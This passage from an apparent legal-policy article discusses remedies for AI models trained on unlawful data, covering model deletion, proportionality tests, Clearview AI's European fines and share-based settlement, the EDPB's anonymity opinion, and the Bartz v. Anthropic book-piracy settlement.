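Courts have dealt with a similar problem in cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts have generally not let a person who set one of the fires escape liability by arguing that the house would have burned anyway, and that argument is even weaker for someone who set both. Likewise, a developer that downloaded 100,000 pirated books should not be able to defend each download by pointing to the other 99,999.

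An author who sues alone should then receive a share of the joint gain. One way to calculate that share is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which is the average of what a book adds across every possible order of adding the books. If the books are equally useful, each author gets $397, which is small but about 30 times what the one-at-a-time method gives.

Suppose the developer had also bought and trained on 100,000 other books of the same kind. Leaving out all the pirated books would then cost it only about $268,000 a year, because the model would learn nearly the same things from the bought ones. The Shapley method would still credit the pirated books with half of the roughly $40 million that the two collections add together. A court that wants to put the developer where it would have been had it acted lawfully should use the smaller number.

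### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend would keep model deletion as a remedy, but he would have a judge first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, as was probably the case for Cambridge Analytica, deletion is proportionate. If the unlawful data were one novel in GPT-4's training set, the judge could see without precise figures that its share of the value is tiny.

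Otherwise, the judge would weigh the developer's culpability and the hardship to each side. Wilf-Townsend compares this with cases in which someone's building extends onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and award the neighbor money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive, and the builder did not know about it. They are much less forgiving of a builder who knew. Wilf-Townsend would generally protect a developer that unknowingly used a small amount of unlawful data, would have to spend heavily on retraining, and has a model that does the plaintiff little continuing harm.

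The judge would also look for a narrower order, such as one requiring filters, further training or a licence fee for each output that closely resembles the plaintiff's work. The fee would give the developer a reason to prevent such outputs, and the judge would not have to choose the technical method. But someone would have to decide how close a resemblance requires the fee, and detect every output that meets that standard.

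In the pirated-book example, the books account for only about 40 percent of the profit, so the result would depend on the other factors. Deliberate piracy would favor deletion, while customers who rely on the model would favor a payment. The same test would give a different result for a single author whose book adds $13. Wilf-Townsend partly addresses this by recommending class actions when many people have small claims.

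Kaminski objects that the test brings back the problem of valuation, which regulators avoided by ordering deletion. This is a real drawback, especially when a developer has fine-tuned a general model on a small, specialized and unlawful dataset that may account for much of the model's commercial value. But judges need only estimate the data's share of that value roughly, as in *Sheldon*, and they can make the developer bear the uncertainty.

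Wilf-Townsend also points out that a private plaintiff can sell the right to enforce a deletion order. If the model is worth more to the developer than its destruction is to the plaintiff, they can agree on a price and the developer can keep the model. A regulator can't easily accept money to let a company keep using unlawful data, and it doesn't know what the victims would accept. He therefore thinks regulators should take extra care before ordering deletion, even when the data accounts for most of a model's value.

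### Users further down the supply chain

The legal scholar Christina Lee objects in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a 2026 article in the *UC Irvine Law Review*, that deletion often affects the wrong people. According to Kaminski's summary of the article, one company may collect the data, another train a general model on it, and a third adapt that model for hospitals or banks. An order to delete the general model could hurt the company that adapted it and that company's customers, while barely affecting the company that took the data.

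The OkCupid case shows how this can happen. OkCupid broke its privacy promises and paid nothing, while Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, deleted its models. But Clarifai's founder had asked OkCupid for the photos, writing that the site must have "a HUGE amount of awesome data", and OkCupid executives had invested in his company. A business that later bought face recognition from Clarifai would have a much better claim to be innocent.

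Gesser and colleagues point out that an order against one model may also force a company to destroy others, because companies often feed one model's output into another. They advise companies to keep records of what they trained each model on, so that they can show which models the disputed data did not affect.

Lee argues that the FTC has been using two remedies under one name. One removes a model because of the data used to build it, as in Cambridge Analytica. The other, like a product recall, removes a model because using it hurts people, as in Rite Aid. A recall does not require wrongdoing, and regulators can choose from measures such as warnings, repairs, refunds and a halt to sales.

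If a model reproduces private letters, a regulator following this approach could first require a filter, and withdraw the model only if the filter failed. If a model merely benefited from unlawful data, Lee's objection supports making the company that took the data pay. But exempting every later user would let a developer protect its gains by selling the model quickly. A fairer rule might exempt only customers who bought without knowing of the wrong, and give them time to find a replacement.

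### The case for a harsh remedy

Supporters reply that milder remedies have not worked against large technology companies. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that model deletion should show companies that illegally collecting data to train AI is "Not worth it". In a discussion of Everalbum, the World Privacy Forum, a research group, wrote that letting a company continue to use a model trained on wrongfully acquired data is much like letting it keep the gains from its misconduct.

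Deletion also avoids putting a price on a privacy violation, which US courts are often reluctant to do. It stops harms that a payment would not, because a face-recognition model can identify people who were never in its training data, just as Kogan's algorithm could score Facebook users who had never taken the survey.

However, deletion does not always deter developers enough. Let V be the model's value, s the share of it that came from the unlawful data, and q the chance that the developer gets caught. The developer gains sV by breaking the law and loses qV on average through deletion, so breaking the law is unprofitable only if q is greater than s.

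Suppose one in four offenders gets caught. If the unlawful data accounts for a thousandth of the model's value, the average loss is 250 times the gain, far more than deterrence requires. If it accounts for 40 percent, as in the pirated-book example, the average loss is smaller than the gain, so the developer still profits on average. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputational damage, and profits earned before the order. It also overstates the loss for a developer that can cheaply retrain on lawful data.

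Wilf-Townsend is therefore right that deletion is excessive for a few unlawful records in a huge dataset. When unlawful data provides much of a model's value, its defenders have a good case for deletion, and probably for a fine too. The FTC could impose both on WW because the case involved children. In most privacy cases it cannot fine a first offender, and its settlement with OkCupid required neither a fine nor deletion.

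### No contested ruling yet

Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had ruled on model deletion, and since then no American judge appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a model over the developer's objection. Federal judges signed several of the FTC's orders, but only after the companies had agreed to them. Texas asked for model deletion when it sued Meta over face recognition, and Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion.

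The closest ruling may be a Munich court's decision in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics they had memorized. The court ordered the company to stop infringing and pay damages. The plaintiff, the music rights society GEMA, had not asked the court to order the models destroyed.

Gesser and colleagues predicted in 2022 that the FTC would keep demanding deletion until a court ruled that it lacked the power to do so. Instead, the agency became more reluctant to demand deletion, though no company had yet challenged its power in court.

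## Clearview AI and payment in company shares

European regulators have ordered Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches to the police, to delete photographs that it copied from the web without permission. The company has mostly ignored the orders. In the United States, where courts can enforce orders against it, lawyers for the people in its database accepted a claim on 23 percent of the company's value instead of cash or deletion. A judge approved the deal in March 2025, but an appeals court overturned the approval in July 2026.

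### How the face search works

Clearview's programs search public websites for pictures of faces. According to the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the company copies each picture along with related data, and software turns the face into a *vector*, a list of numbers like Everalbum's face embeddings. When a customer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software makes a vector from that face too and reports the stored pictures with the most similar vectors. Face-recognition systems commonly measure the similarity of two vectors a and b as

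similarity = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

Two photographs of the same person should score close to 1, and photographs of different people much lower.

The report links each picture to the website it came from. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, noted in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that a search can therefore reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

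Clearview's database has a separate entry for each photograph, unlike the weights of a language model, so the company could remove one person's entries without affecting anyone else's. The trained part of the system is the software that makes the vectors, and it would still work if the company emptied the database.

Clearview's database held about three billion images in early 2020 and ten billion by October 2021. By 2025, the National Law Review put it at more than 60 billion, from sources including social networks, news sites and the payment app Venmo.

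### Fines and deletion orders in Europe

Most of that growth came after regulators began ordering Clearview to stop. The table lists the main decisions under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart.

| Country | Decision | Fine | What Clearview had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Italy |
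| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop collecting and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 | Stop collecting and delete data on people in France within two months |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the data of the person who complained |
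| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations or pay up to €5.1 million more |

The fines outside Britain add up to about €96 million. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview has paid none of them and appealed only in Britain. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision, so it lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. No regulator appears to have confirmed that Clearview deleted the data from that regulator's country.

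Clearview can ignore a final fine with little consequence because it has no EU office whose assets a regulator could seize, and American courts generally don't collect foreign governments' fines. So European authorities have started to look at the people who run the company. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in October 2025, which could expose the managers to jail. A threat of arrest in Europe might worry an executive more than an unpaid fine, though prosecutors would still have to take up the case.

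Regulators can also act against customers. Sweden fined its police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch regulator threatened Dutch users with "hefty fines", according to Fortune (2024). Such action can close a national market without protecting the people who live there. Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice (over £7.5 million fine)* (2023) notes that Clearview had stopped serving British organizations, but customers elsewhere could still search British residents' data.

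### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview's appeal in Britain concerns whether the law applies to it. The GDPR applies to a company outside Europe if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behavior of people in Europe. In 2023 a tribunal decided that the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had no power to issue the fine or the order, because Clearview was serving foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the law did not cover.

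The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that "monitoring" includes automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no person is watching. The law can also apply to a company because its work relates to monitoring by its customers. The exclusion for state activities covers only powers that EU countries have kept for themselves, and selling to a foreign police force doesn't bring a private supplier within it.

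The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the arguments as described by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator. The company disputes that it monitors anyone, that its work relates to its customers' monitoring in the sense the law requires, and that the law covers services to foreign states. If the judges find that Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, it loses regardless of what they decide about its customers.

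Even if Clearview lost on every point, the case would only return to the lower tribunal, which has not yet considered whether the scraping was unlawful or whether the fine was justified. More than four years after the ICO issued its order, Clearview has not had to comply with it.

### Why the American plaintiffs took a stake

Lawsuits against Clearview in the United States began in January 2020, after *The New York Times* described its work. The strongest claims came from Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before collecting a person's face geometry. A victim can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. If one million Illinois residents had each won $1,000, Clearview would have owed $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value of $225 million in January 2024.

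Wayne Andersen, a retired judge who mediated the talks, concluded from the company's accounts that it could not pay even tens of millions. Investors and government contracts had dried up during the litigation. According to the Northern District of Illinois' approval order, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, some lenders also held a security interest in Clearview's technology. In a bankruptcy, those lenders would have been paid first, probably leaving little or nothing for the people in the database.

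The two sides therefore agreed on a payment equal to 23 percent of the company as of September 2023. Nobody would have received actual shares or a vote. A court-appointed settlement master, another retired judge, would have held the claim for everyone and could have turned it into money in one of these ways:

- Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time, and the fund receives the value of the stake.
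- Another company buys Clearview or merges with it, with the same result.
- The settlement master sells the claim to an outside investor.
- By September 30, 2027, the settlement master demands cash instead, equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the approval.

New investment would dilute the stake as it would dilute the founders' shares. If investors bought a fifth of the enlarged company, the 23 percent stake would fall to 18.4 percent, but the company would have more money.

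At the 2024 valuation the stake was worth $51.75 million. Lawyers would have taken 39.1 percent, leaving about $31.5 million. The administrator expected 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the fund, each from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. If 20,000 claims came from Illinois, 30,000 from the other three states and 50,000 from the rest of the country, a claimant would get about $788 in Illinois, $394 in California and $79 in Ohio.

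The cash option might have been worth much less than $51.75 million. For 17 percent of its revenue to reach that amount, Clearview would have had to take in about $304 million over two and a half years, or about $120 million a year. With revenue of $20 million a year, the option would have yielded about $8.6 million before legal fees. The trial judge approved the deal without examining the revenue figures, and the appeals court told her to examine them if the parties returned with a similar deal.

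### Why the appeals court rejected the deal

None of the eight people who originally represented the plaintiffs agreed to the settlement. Their lawyers had variously proposed settling only for limits on Clearview's conduct, continuing the lawsuit until the company went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The lead lawyers replaced the eight with four new representatives, all from the states where each claimant got five or ten shares.

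The Seventh Circuit vacated the approval because nobody had bargained on behalf of the people who would get one share. Illinois law may well justify paying some people more, but without that separate representation the judges could not tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair. They called the replacement of all eight representatives a potential "red flag".

The court did not object to paying victims with a stake in the company. It reasoned that they otherwise faced a serious risk of getting nothing, and that the stake could gain value as well as lose it. The parties can therefore negotiate a similar deal, provided someone represents the other states.

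### Victims who profit from the database

More fundamentally, the objectors complained that the people in the database would earn more if Clearview searched more faces. Public Citizen, an advocacy group representing two of them, argued that the deal effectively made people endorse the activity they had sued over. The judges replied that these objections might carry weight in another case, but that the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. Clearview had copied pictures already on public websites, without hacking or deception, and claims outside Illinois were largely untested. Those are good reasons to accept a modest settlement, but paying people in shares still creates a conflict of interest.

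The stake also gives victims a financial reason to oppose enforcement by the authorities trying to protect them. Vermont sued Clearview separately and could have it banned from the state. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US* quotes a lawyer who warned that more suits like this would jeopardize the money for the class. Collecting the European fines would have a similar effect, since they equal roughly half of Clearview's 2024 valuation.

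One proposal, which the appeals court called intriguing, would let victims sell their shares of the settlement to one another. A victim with moral objections could then take cash immediately and leave the risk to someone with weaker objections, but the seller's face would still be in the database.

The settlement put no new limits on how Clearview used the photographs. An earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in May 2022, had already barred Clearview from giving access to most private companies, and to Illinois agencies until 2027. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool the company is developing that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's background and associates.

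### A person who wanted to be left out

One objector, identified in the approval order only as Lee, wrote "I want the bad behavior to be stopped" and did not care whether Clearview went bankrupt. Under the settlement, someone like Lee could file a claim and receive some money, or formally withdraw and keep the right to sue alone, as 1,008 people did, but neither choice removed a photograph. Anyone who did neither would have given up their claims for nothing. The administrator estimated that its advertisements reached 70 percent of American adults, so even 125,000 claims would have come from fewer than one in a thousand of the people reached.

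A court could have offered something closer to what Lee wanted, because Clearview's entries are separate. More than 20 states supported the objectors, and Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports their argument that the company should at least let everyone in the country opt out. This would probably have had little effect on Clearview if as few people had opted out as filed claims. The company already offers an opt-out in Illinois under the ACLU settlement, and in some other states whose laws require one.

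To opt out, an Illinois resident must upload a photograph. Clearview then blocks their pictures from search results and stops collecting new ones. To recognize the same face later, the company presumably has to keep that person's vector. If it deleted everything, it could collect the person's pictures again. A regulator would therefore have to choose between complete deletion and lasting exclusion, or allow Clearview to keep a vector solely for blocking.

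A stake in Clearview can reasonably compensate someone who objected that the company used their face without paying. Like the companies' settlements with Henrietta Lacks's estate, it pays for past use while the use continues. Even a generous payment would not have addressed Lee's objection. A settlement that combined the stake with a national opt-out would have served both people.

### When unlawful data make a model unlawful

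Clearview's archive is plainly personal data, but it is less clear whether a trained model is. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator.

Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is *anonymous*, and so outside the GDPR, only if personal data about the people in its training set is very unlikely to be extracted from the model itself or to appear in response to a query, whether or not the user was looking for it. Regulators must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with records and tests, including attempts to make the model reproduce its training data. A model built to give out information about the people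 it was trained on, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

The Board set no numerical limit, and the number of users matters. If one query in a million disclosed somebody's data, a service answering 100 million queries a day would do so 100 times a day.

If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case whether the developer's later use of it is also unlawful. They consider, among other things, whether training and deployment serve separate purposes. If another company deploys the model, regulators look at whether it adequately checked how the developer got the data. A hospital that adopted a model after a court had publicly found the training unlawful would have trouble claiming ignorance. This standard is close to the good-faith exception for police, except that the hospital has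 to do some investigation itself.

If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the original breach does not make later use of the model unlawful under the GDPR. Any processing of new personal data, such as a patient's record that a doctor types in, must still comply with the regulation.

This lets a developer keep the general ability it gained from unlawful data, whereas the FTC's orders require deleting any model derived "in whole or in part" from such data. Suppose Clearview trained its vector-making software on scraped faces and nobody could recover a face from the software. The company could delete its archive, keep the software and license it to an airport, and only a fine would take away any of that gain.

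Under the opinion, regulators can fine a developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. In practice this is close to Wilf-Townsend's test, since one unlawful record would rarely justify destroying a large model.

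### How regulators have used the opinion

Regulators have so far used the opinion mostly to set conditions. In 2024, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's regulator raised concerns. After the opinion, Meta made its notices clearer and its objection form easier to use, and the regulator let it begin training in May 2025, subject to a later report on whether the measures worked. That month, a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the training.

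Days after the Board adopted the opinion, Italy's regulator announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis. The regulator also ordered a six-month public information campaign, but did not order OpenAI to erase any model. OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

In its July 2025 guidance, the French regulator tells developers to test whether attackers can extract personal data from a model. It also suggests strong filters around the model as one way to keep the whole system outside the GDPR. Filters suppress the data instead of removing it, so they work only while the developer keeps the weights private.

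### Checking deletion from another country

An erasure order is useful only if someone can find out whether the company obeyed. The French regulator gave Clearview two months to show that it had complied, received no proof, and imposed the further €5.2 million penalty. It could impose fines, though it might not be able to collect them, but it could not inspect computers in the United States. A signed statement would not have proved deletion either, since Aleksandr Kogan had certified that he had deleted the Facebook data while copies remained elsewhere.

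People can test Clearview's database in ways they can't test a model's weights. Someone in Europe can demand a copy of the data the company holds on them, or a regulator could ask a police force with access to search for volunteers who had asked for deletion. If their pictures appeared, Clearview had not complied. If they didn't, the company might have deleted them or only blocked them from the results.

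It is also hard to say which entries a national order covers. Clearview does not record the identities of the people in its database, so it can't select British residents. A picture's web address or the place where it was taken would be a rough guide, but would miss a Londoner photographed in Spain and include an American tourist in London. The company now argues that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This objection would be serious if compliance meant erasing everyone whose residence was uncertain, though Clearview created the difficulty by collecting faces without knowing whose they were.

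An American judge could solve much of the inspection problem. The rejected settlement gave the settlement master the right to examine Clearview's books and interview its managers twice a year, to make sure the victims received their percentage. A new settlement could also give the master technical staff and access to the database and its deletion logs. Europeans would benefit only if Clearview agreed to include them, because the American class covers only people who lived in the United States.

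## Bartz v. Anthropic and the pirated books

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it downloaded from pirate libraries. Under the settlement, which a federal judge in San Francisco approved on July 20, 2026, the company must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was lawful but keeping a pirated library was not, so the money pays for the copies and not for what any model learned from them.

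### How Anthropic collected its books

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, downloaded Books3 in early 2021, knowing that it was pirated. That June he downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from a similar site, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Anthropic could have bought books from many sellers but wanted to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

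Anthropic kept all these files in a central library, and its engineers copied selections from it to train different models. They tested how models changed with more books, fewer books or different ones. Later the company became wary of training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it did not delete them.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licenses and let the conversations lapse. His team then spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often used ones. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic eventually bought a copy of every book that the three plaintiff authors had named in their lawsuit.

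### Why the training was fair use and the pirated library was not

Judges decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. Alsup applied these factors separately to the training, the scanned books and the pirated library.

Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from reading them. He reasoned that people also read books, remember them and write new ones without paying the author each time. He assumed, as the authors argued, that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. But the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given users an infringing passage, and Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public to prevent this. Alsup said the case would be different if the outputs infringed. He also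 dismissed the worry that Claude would help people write competing books, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

Scanning was fair for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each printed copy and replaced it with a single digital one, destroying the original, so the number of copies did not grow. Nobody outside the company received the digital copies.

Alsup found that every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books only to train models, which made the downloads a step in a lawful use. Alsup replied that the company had kept some books it never trained on, and others after deciding not to train on them again. Each download also replaced a copy that the company could have bought. He doubted that any developer could justify pirating a book that was on sale, even if it trained on the book and deleted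 it at once, but he did not have to decide that. Buying the same book later would not remove liability for the piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

Under Alsup's ruling, pirating a book was unlawful, but that did not make it unlawful to train a model on the book. This is almost the reverse of the "fruit of the poisonous tree" rule. An author who won at trial would therefore have been entitled to money for the pirated copy, but would have had little basis for demanding the model.

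### A different answer two days later

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Chhabria (2025) ruled on nearly the same question in the same court two days after Alsup and disagreed with him on two points. Meta had also downloaded books from LibGen, and from a larger collection called Anna's Archive, to train its Llama models.

Chhabria did not treat the downloads as a separate wrong. He reasoned that they were highly transformative because their purpose, training, was. He thought that calling them piracy assumed the answer, because the fair use test decides whether a copy was unlawful. He would have given weight to evidence that Meta's downloads had supported the pirate libraries, for instance by bringing them advertising income, but the plaintiffs offered none.

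Judge Chhabria was much more concerned than Alsup about the harm to book sales. He called Alsup's comparison of training to teaching schoolchildren to write "inapt", since one person with a language model can produce countless competing books with very little effort. Machine-written romances or gardening guides could leave human writers with too few sales to continue. He expected that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. But the 13 authors suing Meta had barely made this argument and had no evidence for it, so Meta won. The decision applies only to those 13 authors.

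The authors' two other arguments failed. They argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but neither side's expert could get it to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any plaintiff's book. That finding does not apply to every author, since Cooper and colleagues found that one Llama model had memorized most of the first *Harry Potter* novel. The plaintiffs also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training, but Alsup and Chhabria both held that authors have no right to a market for licensing a transformative use.

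Even Chhabria, who thinks that most such training is illegal, expects that a developer that loses will often have to pay for a license, and will have to stop only if it can't or won't pay. He doubted that this would halt the technology, given the billions that the companies expect to earn.

### The settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated library. Copyright law lets the owner of a book registered in time ask for *statutory damages*, a sum within a fixed range for each work, without proving any loss. The court then doesn't have to do any apportionment, but the total grows quickly when many owners sue together.

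| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the infringer had no reason to know | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not willful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was willful | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic asked for an early appeal of the ruling on the pirated library and for a pause in the case in the meantime. On August 11, Alsup (2025) refused the pause because he wanted the appeals court to have a full trial record, not just the company's "self-serving and sanitized declarations". The two sides agreed on settlement terms later that month.

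Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave her reasons for approving the deal in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The main terms are:

- Anthropic pays $1.5 billion and gets none of it back, however few owners file claims.
- It destroys the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and all copies made from them, except where the law requires it to preserve evidence.
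- Owners give up claims about the past copying of their books, including for training, up to August 25, 2025.
- Owners keep all claims about what the models output, whether past or future, and about anything Anthropic does from that date on.

A book qualifies for the settlement only if it is on an agreed list. To be listed, it needs a standard identifying number, and its owner must have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within set deadlines. The list has 482,460 works, out of more than seven million pirated copies, though many copies were duplicates. Owners of the other books get nothing from the settlement but keep their claims. Those claims are usually worth much less, because an owner who did not register in time generally cannot seek statutory damages.

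The $3,109 is an average before costs. The judge awarded the authors' lawyers about $101.6 million, a third of the $300 million they first requested. After fees, expenses and a reserve for administration, about $1.378 billion is left, or $2,855 per work. Owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April 2026. If nobody claims the rest, the payment would be about $3,127 per claimed work, which the author may have to share with a publisher. An equal split would leave the author roughly $1,560.

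### Which models trained on the pirated books

One objector asked Judge Martínez-Olguín to make Anthropic delete its models. The judge overruled the objection because deletion was beyond the scope of the settlement and its available remedies. A judge reviewing a class settlement can approve or reject it but can't add terms.

She also quoted Anthropic's statement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data "of any of its commercially released large language models". If that is right, deleting the released Claude models would remove little or nothing that came from those two libraries.

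At first sight, the statement seems to conflict with Alsup's 2025 ruling. He wrote that Anthropic had used portions of Books3, LibGen and PiLiMi to train various models, and cited evidence of at least two selections from LibGen and four from PiLiMi. He also wrote that the books were used to train "Claude and its precursors".

Both accounts can be true if Anthropic released no model trained on LibGen or PiLiMi books. Developers train many experimental models that they never release, and Anthropic was testing selections of books. Alsup had not held a trial, and because he was ruling against the authors on training, he had to accept their version of the facts. He complained that Anthropic had kept the details out of the record. It had given the authors a spreadsheet showing what went into each training mix, then demanded it back.

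Press reports tend to miss this distinction. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* describes the settlement as resolving allegations that Anthropic pirated books to train Claude. The authors did allege that, but the judge who approved the settlement made no such finding about LibGen and PiLiMi and recorded only Anthropic's denial.

The denial does not cover Books3, which Anthropic also used to train models, according to Alsup. Nor does it cover indirect use, such as an unreleased model writing or grading training text for a released one, though nothing in either ruling suggests that this happened. Martínez-Olguín did not mention any independent check of the denial.

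The payment also excludes Books3, since the class covers only books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Alsup listed Books3 as the only source of the pirated copy of *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, by Kirk Wallace Johnson, one of the three authors who brought the case.

Even if no released model trained on the pirated books, Anthropic probably learned from them. Its experiments helped persuade it that books were the most cost-effective way to build a first-rate model, and it later bought millions of them. Destroying the pirated files stops the company from using those copies again but does not remove that knowledge. The duty to preserve evidence may also require it to keep some of the files while other lawsuits continue.

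### Whether $1.5 billion deters

The settlement deters piracy only if it costs more than acting lawfully, even after accounting for the chance that a company never has to pay. The cost of acting lawfully depends on which judge is right about training.

Under Alsup's ruling, a developer only has to buy a copy of each book. Anthropic's price per book is not public, but if buying and scanning a used copy cost $20, the 482,460 listed works would have cost about $10 million. The settlement is more than 150 times that. Replacing all seven million pirated copies with purchased ones would have cost $140 million, about a tenth of the settlement. At that price, piracy has the higher expected cost if the chance of having to pay the settlement is above about 9 percent.

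If training requires a license, what Anthropic paid should be compared with the price of licenses. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a title, with the same amount going to the publisher, to license some nonfiction books to a technology company for three years. At $5,000 a title, licensing the listed works would have cost $2.4 billion, more than Anthropic paid for pirating them, though a bulk buyer might have got a lower price. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licenses for Meta's own models. The company found that publishers often did not hold the rights, and only one quoted a price. It gave up after confirming that LibGen already contained most of the books that some of those publishers were offering.

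Neither calculation includes the value of getting the books sooner. Anthropic had millions of pirated books by mid-2021 and did not start buying books in bulk until 2024. If the pirated copies sped up its research by even a few months, that time may have been worth more than the books. Anthropic could also afford the settlement, since it raised $13 billion from investors in September 2025, the month the parties filed it.

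A company that pirates books for training is also less likely to have to pay than the headline suggests. Chhabria excused Meta's downloads for training, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. Anthropic's potential liability was so large because Alsup let the owners of hundreds of thousands of books sue together. If only the three original authors had sued, the maximum award for the six of their books that he listed as pirated would have been $900,000.

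The payment therefore gives a developer that expects to be caught and sued by a large class a strong reason to buy books instead of pirating them. It gives no reason to pay authors for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys used books and scans them owes the author nothing, and the author earns nothing from the sale. The copyright owners in the settlement are better off than if Anthropic had followed the law as Alsup described it.

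### The objections and the company's position

Fifty-four people and companies filed objections or comments, and many said the money was too little, pointing to the $150,000 maximum and to evidence that Anthropic knew the books were pirated. If a jury had awarded $30,000 a work, the authors would have needed only about a 10 percent chance of winning for a trial to be worth more on average than the settlement. At the $750 minimum, even a certain win would have been worth less.

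Martínez-Olguín thought the objectors ignored the risks. The authors could have lost on fair use and received nothing, and a verdict in the billions might not have survived an appeal, because courts have doubted that statutory damages on that scale are constitutional. Her reasoning is convincing for owners who mainly wanted money, but she could do less for objectors who asked for new licensing schemes, for Claude to credit its sources, or for an end to training on scanned books. She told all of them that the settlement did not extend that far.

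Owners could opt out of the settlement, and 350 did so by the deadline, covering 1,802 works. The judge refused nearly all late requests, but he allowed one author in Mexico to withdraw because she could not understand the English notice. He also let her co-author, who was her nephew, withdraw.

NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) quotes Charles Graeber, an author who represented the class. He was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had obtained a meaningful sum from Anthropic, but hesitated to call the result an all-out win. Other writers told NPR that about $3,100 a title was small compensation for the continuing threat they see in generative AI.

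Anthropic has stressed that it won on training. When it announced the settlement, it called the authors' remaining claims "legacy claims". That description fits Alsup's ruling, which lets the company keep training on books it has bought and scanned. But copyright owners can still sue if Claude reproduces their books, and the settlement's release does not protect training after August 2025 if a higher court later rejects Alsup's view.

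### Payments, appeals and the authors who left

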